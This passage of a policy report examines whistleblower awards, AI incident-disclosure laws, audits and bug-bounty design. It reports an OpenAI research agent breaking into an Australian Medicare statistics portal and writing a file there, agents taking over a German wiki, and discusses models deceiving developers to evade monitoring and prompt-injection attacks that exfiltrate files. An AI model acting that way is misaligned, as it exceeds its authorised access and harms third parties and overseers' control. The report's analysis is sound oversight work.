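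The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June, also contained whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two representatives later split the draft into separate bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved 11 bills in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was awaiting a hearing.

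Trahan's office said that the package's federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Weak federal protection could therefore leave some California employees worse off than under SB 53. By December, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, reportedly so that it would override only state laws that were less strict, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that has not passed by January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, will have to be reintroduced.

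### What an award would pay for

None of the protections described so far would pay anyone for coming forward, but the SEC does pay some whistleblowers. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), someone who gives the SEC original, timely and credible information that leads to a successful case may receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million.

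Suppose a developer tells investors that it has completed a safety test on its new model, and an employee knows that it skipped the test. If the employee tells the SEC, which then fines the developer $20 million for misleading investors and collects the full amount, the employee's award will be between $2 million and $6 million. The table shows the award in other versions of this example.

| What happens | Penalty | Collected | Award |
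|---|---|---|---|
| The developer misled investors and pays in full | $20 million | $20 million | $2–6 million |
| The developer misled investors but runs out of money | $20 million | $4 million | $0.4–1.2 million |
| The developer misled investors slightly | $800,000 | $800,000 | Nothing |
| The developer broke a rule, but the regulator only orders a correction | None | None | Nothing |
| The developer skipped the test, but no law required it and nobody was misled | None | None | Nothing |

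An SEC award depends on whether somebody broke a law and how much they paid for it, not on how dangerous the model is. The SEC can therefore reward an employee who exposes a false statement about safety, but not one who exposes a danger that the developer had no duty to prevent or disclose. To extend awards to AI safety, legislators would first have to create duties backed by substantial fines.

Even where an award is available, an employee would be unwise to count on it. Someone who would lose $2 million in equity and sees a one-in-ten chance of an award would need $20 million to break even. At the maximum rate of 30 per cent, the government would have to collect about $67 million to pay that much. The SEC paid whistleblowers a total of only $60 million in its 2025 financial year, much less than in previous years. Debevoise adds that the agency has also given less priority to enforcing Rule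 21F-17.

Two other federal schemes have the same limitation, since they pay whistleblowers only when there is something to confiscate or recover. A Justice Department pilot programme begun in 2024 pays them a share of the money or property that the government confiscates. The False Claims Act lets them sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the lawsuit recovers.

### Paying for reports of smuggled chips

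The SEC's model fits export controls better. In April 2025, senators introduced the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, and members of the House introduced a matching bill in November. Both would pay people who report violations of US export controls, such as smuggling advanced AI chips to China, and protect them from retaliation. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the bills explicitly make non-US citizens eligible, which makes sense because much of the smuggling happens abroad.

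Someone who knows about a shipment of smuggled chips can identify the shipment, the buyer and the law that was broken. An investigator can check invoices and serial numbers, and the government can fine the company. But an employee who thinks a model is too easy to jailbreak may have good evidence of danger and no broken law to report. The bills are therefore a useful precedent for paying people in the AI industry, but they would not pay anyone for finding flaws in AI models.

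### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

There is little evidence on what would persuade AI employees to speak up, so *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looked at whistleblowers in other fields. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random, spanning 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on most cases, using interviews and news reports to record details such as the person's motives and how the employer reacted.

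At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 26 had some moral motive. Money played a part in eight cases, but this is weak evidence against awards because only four people had used a procedure that could have paid them. Beri and Baker also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who stood to receive 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered. The study found that these whistleblowers' main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, so people with strong moral motives may still accept a reward.

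Employers retaliated against whistleblowers in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases. The lower figure includes only clear cases, while the higher one also includes those with missing evidence. Between 43 and 57 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered damage to their careers, and four received death threats. Before they reported, fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43 per cent, and at least 40 per cent had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

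Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. Beri and Baker warn that this is weak evidence about whistleblowers in general, because those who stay anonymous are less likely to appear on a list of famous ones. They think stress may also have led some people to overlook anonymity.

Their ten recommendations call for a dedicated AI whistleblower office with enough staff to check reports properly. It would pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, probably more than the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent unless the penalties were very high, because AI employees may give up lucrative careers. The penalties would have to exceed what a company could expect to gain by breaking the law. The office would accept anonymous reports and protect them with strong cybersecurity. It would also publicise its work, build trust among potential whistleblowers and advise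 people unsure whether they had seen a violation. Employers could not legally retaliate, and anyone facing threats of violence could receive witness protection.

These proposals are sensible, but the 30 cases provide uneven support for them. The sample includes only people who spoke up and eventually succeeded. Learning whether moral motives lead people to report would require comparing these whistleblowers with colleagues who knew the same facts and kept quiet. If 87 per cent of those colleagues also had moral objections, morality would not explain why some people spoke up and others didn't. Beri and Baker collected information about such colleagues where they could, but it was too sparse to publish.

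The same problem affects the findings on money and retaliation. People who kept quiet because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs don't appear in the sample, so it may understate how much an award or better protection would help. The sample is also small. Money mattered in eight of the 30 cases, so even if the sample were representative of all whistleblowers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 46 per cent.

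The case for awards therefore rests mainly on other research. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that people in experiments reported wrongdoing more often when they were paid to do so. It also found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens moral motives. The case for protection is stronger, since employers in the sample often retaliated even when the whistleblower was right.

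### False reports

Large awards could attract people with weak or invented claims. Beri and Baker reply that a false report affects a company's behaviour only if the office believes it. If false reports often led to fines, companies would expect to be fined whatever they did and would have less reason to obey the law. An office that rejects nearly all false reports avoids this.

A reward program also needs staff to read the tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. According to critics cited by Beri and Baker, only 30 to 50 employees sort the tips, or roughly 500 to 830 tips each per year. An AI office could also receive long, plausible complaints written by language models, as the curl team did with bug reports. Paying only after a successful case keeps false reports from earning money, but it doesn't stop people from sending them in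 the hope of a reward.

### Leaks

An employee who reports a dangerous model may have to reveal how it works. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

The usual approach is to protect only confidential reports to the government. Since 2016, US law has allowed people to reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects "lawful" acts of reporting but does not mention trade secrets, so an employee who used secret test results to report a danger that broke no law might still be at risk. Congress could fix this by extending the trade-secret exception to reports of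 substantial and specific dangers. LawAI suggests a secure government office or hotline for receiving such reports, which would be safer than sending them to any of the 535 members of Congress.

### Bypassed internal channels

A manager can often fix a problem faster than a regulator can investigate it. But the Justice Department pays only for reports of misconduct it doesn't already know about, and Debevoise warns that employees may therefore go to the government without telling their employer. An award based on the size of the penalty could also tempt an employee to delay reporting while the violation grows more serious.

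In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, while at least 83 per cent made their last report outside it. Many people seem to try their employer first and go elsewhere when nothing happens. A company that investigates quickly and explains its decision should therefore keep more reports inside, and SB 53's monthly updates are meant to encourage this. However, few people in the sample could expect an award, so a large one might change this pattern.

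An award scheme could reduce the pressure to bypass managers by treating the date of an internal report as the date of the tip. An employee who told a manager first would then not lose the award to a colleague who went straight to the government. The scheme should still allow people to go to the government first, because a manager who learns of a complaint may destroy evidence or work out who made it.

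## What must developers disclose by law, and does the duty discourage looking?

Employees who know about a risk can usually decide whether to report it, but disclosure laws require their employer to report certain events to the authorities within a set time. Because a company can only report what it knows, a strict duty to report may discourage it from looking for risks.

### What the laws require

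| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A serious incident, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Set by each member state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice (the most capable general-purpose models) | A serious incident involving the model, including a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
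| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | A vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting, or a severe security incident | National cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
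| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident, defined much as in California | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. The Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, so it may apply to a programming agent that runs on the user's own computer. It is less clear whether it applies to a model that people use through a website.

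The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. The AI Act only requires them to report "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets the specific deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

Article 73 will have little effect for some time. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

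Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside audit of a developer's safety work, even if there has been no incident.

### Flaws that have harmed no one

Suppose a developer tests a new agent and finds that text planted in an email can make it send a user's files to a stranger. No attacker has used the flaw yet. Under most of the laws in the table, the developer would not have to report it.

California law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must report a vulnerability within 24 hours only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, so a discovery by a good-faith researcher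 doesn't trigger the deadline.

Some EU duties apply before anyone is harmed. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a company that learns its high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate immediately and inform the authorities. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to tell the maintainer of a software component about any vulnerability they find in it. They will normally have to publish information about vulnerabilities in their own products once they have released a fix.

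Developers of the most capable models must also disclose their safety testing in more general terms. Signatories to the EU's code send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, and California requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers may mention a serious flaw in these documents, but these rules don't require them to report each one.

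Starting with harm limits the number of reports. If every successful attack in a contest like Gray Swan's had to be reported, a regulator would have the same problem as curl's maintainers, on a much larger scale. A duty to report flaws that have caused no harm therefore needs a threshold for seriousness, which is hard to write without agreed severity scales.

### A reporting programme for the US military

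Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a proposal for the US Defense Department, would require prompt reports of both AI incidents and vulnerabilities to a single official. Incidents would include cases where an AI system caused unintended harm or operated outside approved limits, and near misses where its behavior could foreseeably have caused significant harm. Vulnerabilities would include any exploitable weakness or "systemic issue" that could create a safety risk or materially affect a mission.

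The official would decide whether each report needed a response from the whole department, from one programme or only locally. For the most serious category, the department would need a written plan to correct the problem, and would have to confirm that any protective measures in the plan were in place before continuing to use the system. This gives the reports more force than a database would, since someone has to act on them.

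The bill relies on encouragement more than punishment. It sets no deadline beyond "prompt" and no specific penalty for failing to report. It would protect soldiers, civilian employees and contractors who report in good faith from retaliation by the department. From 2027 to 2031, Congress would receive an annual report counting the incidents and vulnerabilities and describing any patterns.

The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), warns that the protection may be weaker than it seems. The department could not punish a contractor "on the basis of that report alone", but this leaves room to punish it for the flaw the report describes. Wiley also finds it unclear who would have to report, and suggests that contractors may be less willing to show the government unfinished models if they then have to report many of the vulnerabilities. Wiley advises such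 contractors, so it has reason to emphasise the burden, but its concern is plausible. If contractors did hold back, the department would lose the chance to find flaws early, when they are often cheapest to fix.

The House passed its version of the bill, including the AI programme, on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 17 November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disputes about military spending and Iran. The programme was still a proposal in early December.

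### Eighty-four days

In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

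| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

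OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, but the agent saw internal file names and unpublished aggregate statistics, and it wrote a small test file to the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovering and reporting the breach to "validating and investigating the facts".

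Probably none of the laws in the table would have required a report of the breach. It injured nobody, so it would not have met most of California's definition, and New York's law was not yet in force. The code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the victim was outside the EU and the model was unreleased. According to a briefing for the responsible Australian minister, the breach had no regulatory implications.

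A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the 84-day delay between the breach and the email. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, about 55 days after the breach. A 15-day deadline like California's, counted from that date, would have made the report due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent it. New York's 72-hour deadline would have made it due 26 days before OpenAI sent it. OpenAI could have shortened the first 55 days only by checking its agents' activity sooner.

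The Australian government also lost time. The portal stayed online for more than five days after OpenAI's email reached a public mailbox for security reports, which the agency checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted the agency could manage the mailbox better and said it tended to attract hoaxes. A legal duty should therefore set a deadline for the developer and name a recipient who is always on call.

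The reporting duty should also allow an incomplete first report, as the Cyber Resilience Act already does by requiring a brief warning first and the details later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

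OpenAI had meanwhile published a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that affect another organisation, have no fixed deadline, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of these as soon as possible. OpenAI may therefore take longest to publish a full account of the cases that outsiders most need to know about.

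A voluntary policy also lets the company decide which incidents count as reportable. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, saying this was not a security incident. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

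OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack. Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed anything before the email. If OpenAI hadn't looked, it might never have had to publish the apology in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) or send an executive to Sydney.

### When ignorance is cheaper

A hypothetical example shows how a duty to disclose can discourage a company from looking for flaws. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a certain flaw. If the developer looks, it will find any flaw that is there and must then disclose it, which costs $2 million in repairs, delays and bad publicity. If nobody looks, a flaw that is there has a 10 per cent chance of surfacing later, which would cost the developer $10 million.

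The average costs are:

- **Looking:** 0.3 × $2 million = $0.6 million.
- **Not looking:** 0.3 × 0.1 × $10 million = $0.3 million.

The developer saves $0.3 million on average by not looking. If disclosure cost only $0.5 million, looking would be cheaper, at 0.3 × $0.5 million = $0.15 million.

More generally, looking is cheaper when disclosing a flaw costs less than the chance that it will surface anyway multiplied by the cost if it does. Here the break-even cost of disclosure is 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million. The 30 per cent chance of a flaw applies equally to both sides, so it matters only if the search itself costs money, as real searches do. If disclosure cost $0.5 million, looking would still be worthwhile as long as the search cost less than $0.15 million.

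The developer's choice not to look can be bad for everyone else. Suppose users lose another $40 million if the flaw surfaces late. Not looking then costs the developer and users together an average of 0.3 × 0.1 × $50 million = $1.5 million, compared with $0.6 million for looking. By not looking, the developer saves $0.3 million but exposes its users to an average loss of $1.2 million.

A developer could also look, find the flaw and say nothing. If a fine for concealment adds $1 million to the cost when the flaw surfaces, saying nothing costs 0.3 × 0.1 × $11 million = $0.33 million on average, much less than disclosing. The fine would have to exceed $10 million before disclosing became cheaper. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, though a single case could involve several violations.

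Protecting whistleblowers makes concealment riskier. If this protection raised the chance of exposure from 10 to 20 per cent, concealing the flaw would cost $0.66 million on average, slightly more than disclosing it. But an employee can't reveal a flaw that nobody has found. Stronger action against concealment may therefore discourage a company from looking for flaws, unless the law also requires it to look.

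The car industry shows that a duty to disclose risks discouraging companies from looking for flaws. US manufacturers must notify the road safety regulator within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Because the deadline depends on the company's own determination, the company has a reason to avoid making one. In 2014, General Motors paid $35 million, then the maximum civil penalty, for reporting a faulty ignition switch too late. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths linked to the switch.

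The regulator's consent order with General Motors included a 2008 presentation in which the company advised employees writing about safety problems to avoid words such as "defect" and suggested "does not perform to design" instead. The presentation shows that a company may try to control what its records reveal about its knowledge. It doesn't prove that the reporting duty caused the delay, since fear of lawsuits would encourage the same habit.

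The next table applies several policies to the example, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Average cost of looking | Average cost of not looking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.6 million | $0.3 million | Not looking |
| Disclosure costs only $0.5 million | $0.15 million | $0.3 million | Looking |
| The developer always pays a $1 million fine for skipping the test | $0.6 million | $1.3 million | Looking |
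| Outside testers expose the flaw half the time | $0.6 million | $1.5 million | Looking |
| The developer must pay for users' $40 million loss | $0.6 million | $1.5 million | Looking |
| An insurer pays 80% of the developer's $10 million loss | $0.6 million | $0.06 million | Not looking |

### Required tests and outside audits

The most direct remedy is to require developers to look for flaws. The AI Act already makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. They can't legally skip testing, but a developer that fears the result can still run a weak test. Talokar and colleagues tried two automated testers on GPT-5.1 and got very different results. A developer could have run either one and truthfully said it had tested the model.

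A useful testing duty would therefore set a minimum level of effort and require the developer to publish its methods. It could also require the developer to keep and regularly review records of what its agents do. In the Medicare case, such a review might have found the breach weeks earlier.

Outside audits make weak testing harder to hide, provided the auditor has little to gain from a good result. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher.

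For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. A second person can check a pollution reading, but two competent auditors may disagree about an AI model. A lenient AI audit is therefore harder to prove wrong, which makes the auditor's independence even more important.

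On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk its reputation but not a fine. If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, the Gujarat experiment gives good reason to treat favourable audits with caution.

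An auditor's access may also depend on who receives the findings. A developer will be reluctant to open its records if the auditor must immediately publish every flaw. It would be safer to let the auditor report most flaws to the developer first, with a deadline for fixing them, and go straight to the regulator only with serious dangers or signs of concealment.

### Leniency for companies that come forward

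Leniency reduces the penalty for disclosure, which in the example is enough to make looking worthwhile. Aviation has a long-running leniency program for individuals. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty if it involved no crime or accident. NASA has received more than two million reports, which suggests that people will describe their own mistakes when the terms are clear.

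The US Environmental Protection Agency rewards companies for looking for their own violations. If a company discovers a violation through a systematic search, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, the agency can waive the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation. If the company comes across the violation by chance, the agency can cut that part by 75 per cent.

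Leniency seems to work best alongside a real threat of punishment, because a company has little reason to confess if nobody is likely to catch it. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own environmental violations if they had recently faced enforcement action, and also if they had immunity for the violations they disclosed.

AI regulators currently have less to offer developers who disclose flaws. California fines large developers for failing to report an incident or breaking their own published safety rules, but the law contains no general penalty for having a flaw. Most of the cost of disclosure comes from repairs, delays and publicity, which a regulator can't waive. A regulator can, however, reduce the publicity by keeping reports confidential. If bad publicity accounted for $1.5 million of the $2 million cost in the example,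 confidentiality alone would reduce the cost to $0.5 million.

California partly takes this approach. It exempts incident reports from public records requests and will publish anonymous summaries every year from 2027. This is reasonable for a jailbreak, but users of the agent that sends files to strangers need to know about the flaw sooner.

### Liability and insurance

Liability changes the developer's choice by making it pay for more of the harm, but under some liability rules a duty to disclose may still discourage investigation. *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models companies that can choose whether to investigate their products. In the model, mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of what a company already knows, but the company may learn less because it can no longer keep bad news to itself. This remains true under negligence,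 where a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care.

In the model, strict liability removes the problem because the company must pay for the harm whether or not it was careless, so it gains nothing by keeping customers ignorant of the risk. Under negligence, internal test results can become evidence that the company knew of a danger and did too little, which gives its lawyers another reason to discourage testing.

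The EU is moving towards strict liability for software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, covers defective software, including AI, that injures people, damages their property or destroys their data. It won't cover every AI flaw. A rejected job applicant has suffered none of these harms, and someone injured by an attacker who used a chatbot may struggle to show that the injury wouldn't have happened without it. A small developer may also be unable to pay for a large disaster, so the threat of a $50 million judgment would deter it little more than the threat of a judgment just large enough to bankrupt it.

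Insurance can ensure that victims get paid, but it can also weaken a developer's reason to look for flaws. In the example, an insurer that covers 80 per cent of the developer's later loss reduces the developer's average cost of not looking to $0.06 million. An insurer can preserve the incentive by requiring tests before it sells a policy, or by charging less to companies that test well. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, built its business on inspecting the boilers it insured.

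Boilers suit this arrangement because inspectors know what to look for and one explosion seldom causes another. Abraham and Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do much less to prevent harm than their supporters claim. AI would be a particularly hard case because insurers have few past losses to use in setting prices, and a single jailbreak that works on several companies' models could produce claims from many customers at once.

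Insurance applications can discourage companies from looking for flaws, just as disclosure laws can. A company that knows about a serious flaw may have to declare it or risk losing its cover, while one that never looked has nothing to declare. An insurer could avoid rewarding ignorance by asking how the company searched as well as what it found, and by charging more when the search was poor.

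## Which reward schemes fit what can be verified now?

Laws and insurers can push a developer to look for flaws, but the search still requires people with the right skills. People who work for prizes have to guess beforehand whether the search will pay.

### What a finder can expect to earn

As far as money goes, a search is worth starting when

chance of being paid × reward > hours × value of an hour.

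Suppose a researcher expects to spend 80 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, or $8,000 in total. To break even, the researcher needs a 32 per cent chance of winning a $25,000 prize or a 16 per cent chance of winning a $50,000 one. The $7,500 maximum that Quinn reported for OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty would not cover the $8,000 even if the researcher were certain to win it.

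Most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, which lowers each searcher's odds of being paid. The next table assumes that several people look for the same flaw, that each has a 32 per cent chance of finding it, and that everyone who finds it is equally likely to report it first.

| Competitors | Chance of being paid | Prize needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | $25,000 |
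| 1 | 27% | $30,000 |
| 4 | 17% | $47,000 |
| 9 | 10% | $82,000 |

A company that advertises its bounty widely lowers the expected reward for each participant. The effect is smaller if the model has many different jailbreaks, because two successful participants may have found different ones.

Few people earn professional rates this way. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 earned an average of about $15 an hour, and nearly all of them earned nothing. In a 2023 study of AI safety bounties for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Patrick Levermore reports that fewer than 1 per cent of HackerOne accounts had ever earned a cash prize, while the top 22 hackers had each earned more than $1 million. HackerOne's users have repeatedly ranked learning new skills above money in the company's surveys.

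The same calculation helps to explain why people send so many bad reports. Someone who has a language model write a report in ten minutes has spent about $17 worth of time. If the reward is $1,000, sending the report is profitable on average when it has more than a 1.7 per cent chance of being right. About 5 per cent of the reports to curl were right in the first half of 2025, and at that rate a sender would still make money on average.

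### Prizes pull effort towards what can be measured

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured tasks, the worker gives up some of that bonus by spending time on the others. One of their examples is a teacher paid by test scores, who may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

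Suppose a company pays a tester $100 an hour to look for jailbreaks and bad medical advice. It can check jailbreaks automatically but has no reliable test for the advice, so it adds a $2,000 bonus for each confirmed jailbreak. If the tester finds one every 20 hours, an hour spent on jailbreaks now earns $200, while an hour spent on medical advice still earns $100. The tester has a good reason to stop reading the medical answers, and the company will record more flaws than before.

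Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when important work is hard to measure, a flat salary may be better than a large bonus. They also suggested assigning easily measured and hard-to-measure work to different people. This division suits the search for AI flaws. A company can offer outsiders prizes for flaws it knows how to check, and pay a salary to people who look for the rest.

Even a careful scoring system can lead people to neglect some harms. In Twitter's 2021 contest, judges gave more points to a bias that affected more users. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, argued that this discouraged people from looking for harm to small groups, such as transgender people. Twitter could have avoided this by scoring the harm to each affected person and offering a separate prize for flaws that affect small groups.

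### Five ways to pay

| Design | What someone must verify | Who judges | Who pays | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed challenge with a set prize | The attack meets a published target | Software, with people to hear appeals | Developer or independent organiser | Fool the scorer or submit slight variants |
| Panel that judges open submissions | The failure is real, systematic and important | Experts | Developer or independent organiser | Present only the most striking examples |
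| Trusted testers with deeper access | The testers are skilled and honest, and their reports are right | Developer's staff, perhaps with outside experts | Developer | Keep or leak secrets |
| Salaries or grants for searching | The search was thorough | Employer or funder | Developer, government or charity | Pad the hours or search where it is easy |
| Rewards funded by fines | Somebody broke a rule | Court or regulator | The violator or its insurer | Blackmail the violator, or report on behalf of a friend |

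A fixed challenge is the easiest scheme to run today because the organiser settles most disputes before it starts. It works for agent hijacks and for jailbreaks that must get a model to answer preset questions. The organiser can test each winning method on similar, unpublished questions to stop finders from tailoring attacks to the published questions or the scorer.

Globus-Harris and colleagues designed a challenge for finding bias that uses the same precaution. A finder submits a group of people for whom a model makes too many mistakes, together with a better model for that group. Software checks the claim on data the finder has not seen and, if the claim holds up, adds the improvement to the original model. The reward depends on the size of the group and the size of the improvement.

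For example, suppose a hiring model is wrong about 20 per cent of all applicants and 40 per cent of older women, who make up 5 per cent of applicants. A finder's model reduces the error rate for older women to 25 per cent. This lowers the overall error rate by 0.75 percentage points (5 per cent of 15 points). If the company pays $10,000 per point, the finder earns $7,500. The overall error rate can't fall below zero, so the company will never owe more than $200,000.

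Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the system with 83 students in 36 teams, and the teams that combined their own analysis with automated search did better than teams that used algorithms alone. But the method needs data with known right answers, which an employer may not have for applicants it rejected. It also can't detect harm to people who are missing from the data. Like Twitter's contest, it pays less for finding flaws that affect small groups.

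A panel works better when nobody can write a test in advance, as with a pattern of misleading legal advice. But finders have to guess what the panel will value. People who had organised AI prizes told Levermore that vague criteria put off established researchers.

Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR AI, suggested to Levermore that finders could propose a flaw before looking for it. A finder might offer to show that a model flatters men and women to different degrees. If the organiser thought this worth knowing, it would set a price for a convincing demonstration.

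Agreeing beforehand that a flaw would be important could greatly reduce the prize needed. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example has a 64 per cent chance of proving a flaw and a 50 per cent chance that the panel will then consider it important. The chance of payment is 32 per cent, so the prize must be $25,000 to justify the search. If the panel agrees beforehand that the flaw is important, $12,500 is enough. The panel still has to judge the evidence, and it has to review proposals as well as reports, so a small organiser might want to limit the number of proposals it accepts.

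An organiser that uses trusted testers does part of the checking before the search, by choosing people whose reports it expects to be good. More companies are doing this as reports multiply. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also planned an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers. Selection reduces junk reports, but it also shuts out unknown people with good ideas unless they can earn an invitation, such as by doing well in a public challenge.

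Salaries and grants cost more per hour than bounties but let the funder decide where people look. Anthropic paid about $20 per hour of searching in its first jailbreak bounty, a fifth of the $100 assumed earlier, because most participants effectively donated their time. But volunteers choose problems they enjoy, and few will volunteer to check whether a chatbot gives wrong advice about housing benefits.

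The funder also needs to know whether a salaried team is searching well, since a team might report "nothing found" because the model is safe or because the testers didn't look hard. One way to check is for the company to secretly add flaws to a test system. If it adds 20 and the team finds 15, the team is catching about 75 per cent of flaws like those. Its overall rate could be lower, because unfamiliar flaws may be much harder to find.

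### What Levermore proposed in 2023

Levermore lists 11 people whom he interviewed, among them staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, HackerOne and ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR. He concluded that safety bounties were worth trying and recommended three models, with the most valuable first:

| Model | Suggested top prize | Estimated cost of a trial, excluding staff |
|---|---|---|
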